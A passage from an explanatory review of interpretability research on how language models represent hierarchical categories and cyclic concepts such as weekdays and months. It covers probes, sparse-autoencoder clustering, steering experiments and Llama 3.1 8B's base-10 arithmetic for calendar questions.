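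Sakata and colleagues approximated the model's own computation instead of fitting a classifier to labels. Given a text such as "Osaka is part of", they measured how small changes in the activation for "Osaka" affect the later activation for its parent, "Japan". They averaged this over many examples to get one linear map for each domain and level of the hierarchy. Applying the map in reverse to a parent's activation gives a direction on which its children should score highly, so the method can produce directions for parents absent from training. They trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on places in Asia and Africa, which is a harder test than using new sentences about familiar classes.

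They scored each direction on accuracy, the share of children assigned to the correct parent, and on intervention success. Intervention success is the share of cases in which subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new parent's at every layer made the model prefer the new parent. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B and for a linear support vector machine, an ordinary linear classifier. The classifier's training set included some of the test data, because it can't predict labels it has never seen.

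| Domain | Linear classifier: accuracy | Linear classifier: intervention success | Map from the model's computation: accuracy | Map from the model's computation: intervention success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 55% | 58% | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 36% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| People | 63% | 32% | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 72% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 55% | 28% | 72% | 57% |

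The classifier identified organisations much more accurately than places, but steering with its directions worked much less well for organisations. Its accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether its directions affected the model's behaviour. Accuracy was also a poor guide when comparing models. On a set of examples shared by four models, the maps for organisms were 80% accurate in Qwen3 14B, but interventions succeeded only 12% of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B, the maps were 90% accurate and interventions succeeded 65% of the time.

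Both scores peaked when the inverted map used 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. Sakata and colleagues describe this as a low-dimensional subspace, which is true relative to the whole activation, but it is large relative to the number of categories. The hierarchy of people has 35 categories at its second level, and a full simplex with 35 corners needs only 34 dimensions. The result narrows down where the information lies but doesn't show how the categories are arranged there.

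They then trained a map on one domain and used it on another. Accuracy remained fairly high for many pairs, but intervention success dropped sharply, in some cases almost to zero. The part of the map that transferred was mostly not the part that changed the model's predictions, so a probe that transfers from people to places does not by itself show that the model has one general hierarchy direction. The subspaces that the maps use also overlapped less between domains than within them. The domains do resemble one another in overall shape. Sakata and colleagues compared them using a method from topology that does not match points one to one, and found distances of 0.3 to 2.5 between hierarchical domains and around 4.3 between those domains and nouns from ordinary text.

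### Hierarchy from word counts

If the geometry in the vocabulary is more than an artefact, it still needs an explanation. Park and colleagues derive it from the requirement that a concept vector change its target and nothing else. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive nearly the same geometry from how often words appear near each other.

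Nava and Wyart start from word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a vector based on its neighbours in text. Earlier theory had shown that these vectors follow from a table that gives, for each pair of words, how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. Nava and Wyart checked that this value is higher for words that are closer in WordNet and falls roughly exponentially with distance. They then assumed that it depends only on distance.

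In a four-word example, flower and tree are siblings under "plant", and bird and fish are siblings under "animal". Suppose the table has 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for siblings and 0.1 for words from different branches. These numbers are also the dot products between the word vectors. The main directions of variation are the eigenvectors of the table, and each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along its eigenvector.

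- All four words with the same sign: 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6.
- Plants positive, animals negative: 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2.
- Flower against tree, or bird against fish: 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 each.

The broad split between plants and animals comes before the finer splits whenever siblings co-occur more than words from different branches. The direction from plants to animals is exactly perpendicular to the direction from bird to fish, because bird and fish have the same relation to every plant. This symmetry in the word counts produces the right angle without any hierarchy or clean-steering requirement being imposed on the vectors. Nava and Wyart prove the general version for binary trees of any depth.

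They tested the prediction on many small trees sampled from WordNet, up to 5,000 per root word. In both word2vec and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the leading directions matched the theory much better than when they shuffled the words. The match was similar with and without whitening, so whitening, a main target of Golechha and colleagues' criticism, can't explain the match.

Nava and Wyart also computed Park's cosine between a parent vector and a child's refinement, using vectors built only from the idealised word counts. The cosine was close to 0 but not exactly 0, even without noise, while shuffled parents gave values well away from 0. The theory applies directly only to word2vec. It leaves out words with several meanings and does not describe how a transformer builds its activations from context. For the vocabulary vectors, though, it makes a strong case that the geometry reflects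 real structure in language without being evidence of a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart relate it to work in which the same kind of statistics predict other shapes for other kinds of words, including a circle for the months.

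## Days and months: classes arranged in a circle

Weekdays and months, unlike the nouns in the previous section, have a cyclical order, with Monday following Sunday and January following December. A softmax probe can classify the day whether or not a language model's activations reflect this cycle. Engels and colleagues made the case for circles with other methods. They found circular arrangements without using labels, fitted a probe designed for cycles, and changed the activations to test whether the model's answers changed accordingly.

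### When two coordinates make one feature

Engels and colleagues count a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts, a and b, that are independent or never occur together. The parts are independent if p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). A two-dimensional normal distribution can always be split this way, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent. The parts never occur together if a fixed share of the points has b exactly zero and the rest lie elsewhere. A full circle cannot be split in either way, as the first section explained.

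Real activations are too noisy for an exact test. Taken literally, the condition on parts that never occur together would classify even seven single points on a circle as reducible, since a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution. Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of reducibility with two indices, computed for two-dimensional clouds of points.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one coordinate gives about the other, so a high index means no rotation makes them independent. The team tried 1,000 angles and sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each one. The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fits inside a narrow straight band at any position and angle. The band extends on each side of its centre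 line by a tenth of the points' root mean square distance from that line. A low index means few points lie close to any one line.

For the weekday plane in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues report a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Seven perfectly tight, equally common clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon would have indices of about 1.95 bits and 0.29. The GPT-2 values are far from these, so the indices are more useful for comparing point clouds than for showing that any one cloud is irreducible.

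### Finding the circles without labels

The search used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The weights are never negative, and training penalises the network for using many vectors at once.

This penalty favours representing a circle with many dictionary vectors instead of two. Two vectors are enough to span the plane, but most points on the circle would need both. If each vector covers only a short stretch of the circle, the autoencoder can use fewer at a time. Engels and colleagues checked this on artificial data, and the ten vectors in their dictionary spread out around the circle. Neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, so grouping a dictionary by cosine similarity should bring them together.

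For each group, the team rebuilt the activations from that group's vectors alone, skipping activations that used none of them, and plotted the principal components of the result. In an artificial ten-dimensional space with two circles in separate planes, this procedure recovered both circles almost exactly.

Engels and colleagues then applied the method to layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half by eye. Three clusters showed circles in the correct order: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the cluster was active, which also set the radius of the circle, so they suggest the overall shape is closer to a cone.

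To check their choice, Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. When they combined the indices in a second way, days came 8th, months 105th and years 12th, so the rank of months depends heavily on the formula. They say that they do not know whether the other high-scoring clusters contain structure that they failed to interpret.

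The team trained its own autoencoders for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, with 65,536 dictionary vectors each. At layer 8, they obtained about 2,700 clusters, inspected about 2,000, and again found circles for days and months. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January. Independent directions for each day and month name would not explain these positions. The team found no other clear example in Mistral, so circles may be rare, or the method may miss most features with more than one dimension.

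### A probe with two outputs

The circular probe changes the target of the regression, so that it no longer has to jump at the end of the week as the day's number does. If Monday is a = 0 and Sunday is a = 6, each day gets the angle 2πa/7, and the probe predicts the two coordinates of that point:

(cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7).

Monday's target is (1, 0), Tuesday's is (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday's is (0.62, −0.78), so Monday is equally far from both of its neighbours. The probe is still linear, since each coordinate of its output is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The predicted day is the one whose target is closest in angle to the output. Months work the same way, with 12 targets instead of 7.

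Mistral's activations have 4,096 numbers, and the weekday task has only 49 prompts, so an unrestricted linear map could fit any targets at all. Engels and colleagues first reduced the activations to their top five principal components. If W is the matrix that does this, the probe is the 2-by-5 matrix P that minimises the sum, over all prompts, of

|PWh − (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7)|².

This leaves ten weights to fit. In the idealised example from the first section, such a probe has an R² of 1 when the days lie on a circle, but only 0.33 when they lie on a line. It can therefore distinguish the circle from the line, which a softmax probe cannot do.

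A good circular fit cannot rule out a simplex, because some linear map sends a simplex's seven corners to seven points around a circle in any order. The reduction to five components helps only a little, since the seven corners span only six dimensions. A good fit therefore needs controls and evidence from methods that do not use the labels. The clustering provided such evidence, and so did ordinary principal component plots, in which the top two components showed the days or months in a circle at many layers, though not all.

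### Replacing only the circular part

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), places a successful probe near the lower end of a scale of claims about features and requires an intervention for claims near the upper end.

Engels and colleagues used calendar arithmetic for their interventions. Each weekday prompt introduces the exercise and ends with a phrase such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days give 49 prompts, and twelve starting months and durations of one to twelve months give 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among all days or months.

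| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a circle in the activations does not imply that the model can calculate with it. In 13 of its 18 weekday errors and 17 of its 19 month errors, Mistral named the day or month just before the correct one. These near misses would be expected if the answer depended on a position in the cycle, but a model that counted in steps and stopped one short would make the same mistakes.

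The intervention works as follows on the prompt above, where the correct answer is Wednesday.

1. Take the activation of the token "Monday" at one layer and replace it with the average over all prompts. This removes information about the particular day.
2. Choose another day, such as Friday, and make the smallest change to the average activation, within the five components, that moves the probe's output to Friday's point on the circle.
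3. Let the model finish. If its later layers read the starting day from this plane, it should now favour Sunday over Wednesday.

The only information about Friday that enters the model is a pair of numbers computed from the label. The team averaged out the rest of the activation because it might contain other copies of the original day, which could compete with the new one. They ran every substitution, 294 for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. A negative value means the new answer has the higher logit.

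They compared this with three other changes to the same token:

- replacing the whole activation with the one from a prompt about the new day
- replacing only its top five principal components and leaving the rest alone
- replacing the whole activation with the average over the task

In the early layers of both Mistral and Llama, setting the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. It also usually worked better than replacing the five components, but this comparison is limited because only the five-component version left the rest of the original activation in place. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17 because, as separate tests showed, the model had by then copied the day to the last token of the prompt.

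The probe had been fitted to the same kind of prompt, so its plane could have been specific to those prompts. Engels and colleagues tested this at layer 8 of Mistral by fitting a circular probe inside the plane that the autoencoder clustering had found. This probe was slightly less effective at layer 8, with an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary circular probe, but it was much more stable across layers. When they applied both layer 8 probes at layer 6, the ordinary one had almost no effect, at 0.029, while the one from the clustering plane still reached −2.32.

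In another experiment, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points off the circle, with radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles. They conclude from the answers at layer 5 that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle.

These results show that, with everything else averaged out, two numbers are enough for the later layers to identify the day mentioned in the prompt. They do not show that the plane is necessary, which would require removing it, leaving the rest of the activation intact, and checking whether the model still answers correctly. They also do not settle whether the model does its arithmetic with angles or whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues explored the question of continuity with phrases such as "very early on Monday".

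The answers also form a circle, but it is harder to see. At the last token, the top principal components showed no clear pattern for the day the model was about to name. The team then used a regression to subtract everything the starting day and the duration could explain separately. In what remained, the answers formed a very clear circle at layer 25 of Mistral. A principal component plot can therefore miss a circle when other sources of variation hide it.

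### How word counts produce a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to how often words appear near each other. A model therefore does not need to do calendar arithmetic to arrange days or months in a circle. Nava and Wyart, two of the paper's coauthors, relate their own account of hierarchies to this work.

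As with the plants and animals in the previous section, we start from a table of how much more often two words co-occur than chance would predict. Suppose the entry for two days of the week depends only on how far apart they are: 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Each row is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a table is called circulant.

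The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves. Take a wave that goes around the week k times, with the value cos(2πkj/7) at day j, and multiply it by the table. The result for each day is a weighted sum of the wave at that day and at pairs of days equally far before and after it. Because cos(x − y) + cos(x + y) = 2 cos x cos y, each pair contributes a fixed multiple of the wave's value at the day in the middle. The table therefore only rescales the wave, by the factor

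1 + 2[0.5 cos(2πk/7) + 0.2 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7)].

The same argument works for a sine wave, with the same factor. The eigenvalues are:

- the same value for every day (k = 0): 2.6
- once around the week: 1.35, for both the cosine and the sine
- twice around: 0.54 for both
- three times around: 0.30 for both

Subtracting the average of the seven word vectors removes the k = 0 part. The first two principal components are then the cosine and sine of the wave that goes around once, so plotting one against the other puts the days on a circle in calendar order.

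In this example, the circle accounts for only 62% of the variation between the days. The other four eigenvalues are smaller but not zero, so the seven points still span six dimensions. Without noise, a linear probe could separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, although no straight line could separate them on the perfect circle in the plot. If all pairs of different days had the same entry in the table, the six eigenvalues would be equal and the days would form a simplex. A flat circle and a simplex are two ends of a range, and real word vectors can lie in between.

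Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 3.37 million articles from English Wikipedia. The entries for pairs of months depended mainly on the interval between them and fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. When the fall is exponential, the squared size of the nth wave is proportional to 1/(1 + (πσn)²), where σ sets how quickly co-occurrence decays and the year has length 2. The slowest wave is therefore always the largest, so the circle appears first and the finer waves appear as bends in further dimensions. In three dimensions, the months form a saddle. The team found the predicted circle in word vectors built from these counts and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B.

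May is an exception because the word is also a common verb, which distorts its co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues therefore left it out when they computed the principal components of the word vectors. In Gemma, May stayed out of place in every layer when the prompt was a single month name. When the prompt made clear that the word was a month, the distortion faded as the activations passed through the network. A static count of word pairs cannot explain this correction, and the team's proofs apply only to word vectors.

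To test whether the circle in the word vectors depends on months appearing near each other, the team reset every month-to-month entry in the table to the level of chance. With 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months (again without May) still formed a circle in the right order.

Their explanation is that many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August. If each word has a preferred time of year, and words co-occur only because they share a season, then the entry for any two words depends on the distance between their preferred times. The matrix of entries for all the seasonal words is then approximately circulant. Its leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects them. Ten highly seasonal words were enough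 to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

### Circles from compression and circles from arithmetic

Karkada and colleagues' theory assumes a method that works directly on the table of word pairs. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small non-linear network in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* and found the same shape. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia text. The network had to compress this list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it.

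When the compressed list had 1,000 numbers, the vectors for the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. The overlap between vectors helped the network, because "December" in a passage raised its estimate that the passage also contained "Christmas". If a passage mentioned every month, the months' contributions to the estimate for "Christmas" nearly cancelled, because they came from all around the circle. A linear decoder could still recover which months were present, with an R² of 0.98.

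The circle depended on how tightly the network had to compress. As Prieto and colleagues let the network use more numbers, the month vectors became nearly perpendicular and the circle faded, while the Roman numerals from one to ten still showed an ordered structure. The text did not change, so the same statistics can produce either a circle or something close to a simplex.

Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113, a task where co-occurrence could not produce a circle. Each pair of numbers appeared only once across the training and test data, so no number occurred more often with its neighbours than with any other. The network still developed circles, because sines and cosines are useful for this calculation. When the researchers kept only the sine and cosine directions and averaged out the rest, which made up over 90% of the dimensions, accuracy fell from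 100% to 94%. When they removed only the sine and cosine directions, accuracy fell to 3%.

They propose to distinguish the two kinds of circle by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together. This test works for modular addition but is less helpful for weekdays and months in a language model, because their names co-occur according to the calendar and some models also have to calculate with them. GPT-2's circles probably come from co-occurrence statistics alone, since it cannot do the arithmetic. The circles in Mistral and Llama could have arisen in the same way and still be used by later layers.

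## Whether the weekday circle is continuous, and whether the model computes with it

A good circular fit doesn't show whether the circle is continuous, meaning that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents something, such as Monday night. Nor does it show whether the model computes "two days from Monday" by moving around the circle. The probe's training targets are seven separate points, so its R² can be just as high if the model never produces anything between them. Later layers could also read the starting day from the circle and then do the addition in some other way.

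### Evidence for a continuous circle

In Engels and colleagues' plots of the autoencoder clusters, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours. To look for intermediate values, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the layer 30 activations onto the top two principal components of the activations for the plain day names. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, but they did not test whether these shifts affect the model's output.

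Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, looked for continuity in the model's behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and saved the activation at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each answer, which gave seven points, and drew a smooth closed curve through them.

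They did the same with the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They took square roots so that ordinary distances between the lists would sensibly measure how much two outputs differ. The outputs also formed a loop in calendar order, because the model gave most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours. Distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve had a correlation of 0.99. When they used straight-line distances between the activations instead, the correlation was 0.89.

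Wurgaft and colleagues then steered the model by replacing its activation with 50 points along a path from one day to another. When the path followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas on a straight path it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Outputs on the curved paths also stayed closer to the loop of normal outputs, scoring 0.34 compared with 0.93 for straight paths (lower is closer).

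They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would move the output smoothly around its loop. These activations followed the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence about continuity, because it compares only the seven days with one another. The steering results are more relevant, since most of the 50 points lie between days.

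### Steering at an early layer and at a late layer

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, built the same kind of curve but steered at layer 2, on the token that names the day. They put each of the seven days into 20 plain sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and measured the effect at the final full stop. They avoided questions about days in the main experiment because a prompt that forces the model to choose a day could make its response look discrete. Day names account for 74% of the next-token probability at the answer position of such questions, but only 2% at the end of the plain sentences.

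As they moved the activation around the curve in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so a graph of the total change looked like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. They repeated the experiment with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions and again got steps at layer 2 and a smooth response at layer 28. The two teams' measurements agree, so the dispute is about what a smooth response at a late layer implies.

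By layer 28, the output depends fairly directly on the activation. At the very last step, each logit is a dot product with the activation, so moving the activation in a straight line from one day to the next changes the log-odds between the two days at a constant rate. If the log-odds of Monday against Tuesday fall from 2 to −2, Monday's share of the two days' probability is 88% at the start, 73% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the midpoint, 27% at three quarters and 12% at the end. The probability changes smoothly even if no sentence ever produces an activation between the two days.

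A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can amplify some differences and suppress others. Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast between the days and the gaps grew from layer to layer, so it doesn't arise only when the model converts its last activation into words. On the calendar questions, the comparison involves more than depth, because steering at layer 2 changes the day in the question, while steering at layer 28 changes the day in the answer. The team could not test the answer position at an early layer, because steering at that position had no effect on the answer until about layer 18.

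### Seven regions of low sensitivity

The team also measured sensitivity away from the curve. They moved the layer 2 activation to points at 56 angles and 17 distances from the circle's centre. At each point, they computed the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each number of the layer 2 activation on each number of the layer 28 activation. The overall size of this matrix had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the days like spokes.

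Gupta and colleagues interpret low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally produces that kind of activation. Earlier work found that small changes to such activations have little effect downstream. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes natural activations as lying in separate basins and proposes that later layers move slightly displaced activations back into them. If this is right, the seven minima are natural states, and the model does not normally use the gaps between them.

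The size of the effect depends on the direction of the small change. Each value in the table is the later activation's sensitivity between days divided by its sensitivity at the days themselves, so 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
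| Random, at right angles to the space of the seven days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The spokes come from the measure that covers all directions, where the difference is only 12% in Llama and practically absent in GPT-2 XL. The difference along the ring is much larger, but a model that holds a continuous position at layer 2 could also produce it if later layers round that position to the nearest day. Its response would then change slowly near each day and quickly between them.

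The day names could also have produced the pattern, since the vocabulary has seven of them and no words for the points between days. Gupta and colleagues tested this by excluding 14 day-name tokens from the output. The signal became much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. Each day name's logit peaked near its own day, while the tokens whose logits rose and fell seven times around the ring were unrelated to weekdays.

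Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the day names contribute substantially to the pattern. They also say it is unclear what causes regions of low sensitivity and whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. A different curve through the same seven points might also avoid the sensitive regions. Gupta and colleagues chose Wurgaft and colleagues' method of drawing the curve because they wanted to know whether the points on such a curve mean anything.

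### What might lie between two days

If the gaps represent something, some text should produce activations in them. Gupta and colleagues tested the time of day, uncertainty between two days, and ordinary web text.

To vary the time of day, they used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. The first principal component of the day-name activations mostly tracked the hour, while the second and third contained the weekday circle. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

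The remaining variation reproduced Engels and colleagues' finding that early hours move a day towards the previous one and late hours move it towards the next. But no shift exceeded 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If one full turn represented a week, 6.3° would correspond to about three hours, which is far too little to place 11 p.m. near the following day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.

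The team then tested whether the model uses position on the ring to predict an hour. They gave it openings such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed an average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. They changed the activation of the day's token in three ways, all of the same size:

- Moving it along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute.
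- Moving it in a random direction changed the predicted hour by less than 0.03 hours.
- Moving it in the direction that separates "early" from "late", after removing the part along the ring, made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

The model therefore represents the time of day in a way that affects its predictions, but this representation lies almost entirely off the weekday circle. This is stronger evidence than the sensitivity map that the circle does not represent continuous time, because it does not depend on how we interpret low sensitivity.

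The test of uncertainty used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. When the wording was evenly split between two days, the activations at the final full stop stayed near one of the two days' spokes and moved inwards. If the ring represented uncertainty, they should lie partway along the arc between the two days. Their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than for a sentence that committed to one day. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

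A plot of averages would have hidden this. When some activations lie near Monday's spoke and others near Wednesday's, their mean falls between the two even if no single activation does. The team therefore analysed the two groups separately.

The evidence on uncertainty is less clear than the evidence on time. The typical angle from the nearest spoke was about 0.2 of the step between neighbouring days, for both committed and evenly split sentences. Points spread evenly around the whole ring would average 0.25, so the activations cluster only loosely around the spokes. A continuous ring gives the most natural prediction for pairs of neighbouring days, but for those pairs the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

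Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of ordinary text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a day name. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the circle and the rest to test it. At first, the gaps between days looked well filled, because activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart.

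The context could have caused this spread by rotating days around the ring or by shifting all seven days in the same direction. To tell which, the team replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters, so the preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it. A single activation can therefore land between two days on a plot without representing an intermediate time.

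This test covers only tokens that name a day. Other words can fall between the days, as "weekend" did between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral, described in the previous section. But "weekend" could be another separate state, so its position doesn't show that the circle is continuous.

Together, the tests on time and web text make seven separate states more likely than a continuous ring, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. Gupta and colleagues do not regard the circular order as an illusion. They note that weekdays, which have only seven values, may be more likely to form separate states than continuous concepts such as colour, which they leave for future work.

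We can reasonably interpret a circular probe's output as the nearest day, but we can't interpret the exact angle. For example, an output a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday doesn't mean Monday evening.

### Counting past the end of the year

Even if the circle is only seven separate points, the model could still do arithmetic with it by rotating from one point to another. Small networks trained only on modular addition calculate with circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does the same with weekdays, months and hours. They conclude that it first adds ordinary numbers in base 10 and then converts the sum into a day, month or hour. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

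The model's mistakes already suggested something like this. On a circle, "four months after January" and "four months after November" both take a 120-degree turn, so they should be equally easy. If January is counted as 1, ordinary addition gives 5 and 15, and only 15 goes past the end of the year. The table shows the model's accuracy by how far the sum went past the end of the cycle, with Monday also counted as 1.

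| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

Larger sums also tend to involve longer durations, which could make the questions harder for other reasons. Feucht and colleagues had to intervene on the model to find out what it was computing.

### Moving a sum into a calendar question

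They used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a small subspace containing one quantity in a calculation, such as the starting month. It trains a matrix R, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, while the model stays fixed. The intervention takes the activation h from one prompt and the activation h′ from another, and replaces h with

h + RRᵀ(h′ − h).

This copies the part of h′ that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If the subspace holds the starting month, copying that part from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. Training adjusts R so that copying produces the expected answers, and the team then tested R on held-out pairs of prompts.

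They applied this method to the last token of the prompt, using subspaces of up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums. After attention, each transformer layer processes every token separately with a small network called an MLP. Just before the MLP of layer 18, replacing the starting month had a 93% success rate and replacing the duration had a success rate of about 97%. Just after it, the rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but replacing the answer now had an 85% success rate. Weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6+8=" showed a similar change at the same place, although the two numbers in a plain sum were harder to separate. The MLP of layer 18 therefore performs much of the computation that combines the starting point with the duration.

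A similar change in every task could come from one shared mechanism or from separate mechanisms in the same layer. Feucht and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by copying information from one task to another, using the combined answer subspaces of both tasks. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Transfers into month questions worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, transfers worked at least 40% of the time.

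In the reverse experiment, copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer 14. Across month questions, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions, because the sums in those questions are always small.

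Two questions with the same answer month could also produce different numbers. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but copying them into an addition prompt gave 3 and 15. If layer 18 held only a position in the yearly cycle, that difference would already have disappeared. The sum was often correct even when the model named the wrong month. For wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30, 63% of interventions recovered the right number. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month.

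### Circles for the digits of a sum

Addition in base 10 does involve circles, but not circles of 7 days or 12 months. Feucht and colleagues found them with Fourier probes, which are circular probes for numbers. For a sum n and a period T, the probes predict cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), which repeat whenever n increases by T. A circle with period 10 gives the sum's last digit, one with period 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and one with period 5 gives the remainder after division by 5.

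The team trained these probes on plain addition for periods up to 150, and the probes could reliably recover periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the team applied the same probes, without retraining, to layer 18 activations from calendar questions, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared too. For "six months after August", the sum of 14 would be at the even position on the circle with period 2, and at position 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10. The sums 4 and 24 have the same three positions, so the model needs longer periods, such as 20 and 50, to distinguish 4, 14 and 24.

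To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues set them to a different sum and let the model finish its answer. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7 (4 + 3), so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the interventions moved probability to the intended answers. But they needed a radius ten times that of the model's normal activations on these circles, and they largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that these circles alone don't fully control the later calculation.

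They also found individual neurons that compute the sum. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by the neuron's current value. They selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 (about 0.2% of the layer's neurons) whose vectors lay most strongly in the subspace for the answers to plain sums. The table shows accuracy on durations of up to one cycle after setting either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero.

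| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons set to zero | Only the 28 neurons kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. A neuron's value is the product of two factors, so it can respond to combinations of its inputs. For questions about hours, one factor of a period 5 neuron is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the duration is one more than a multiple of five. The outputs of several such neurons add up to a vector that points to the right place on the circle. Two neurons handle odd and even sums, and setting just those two to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

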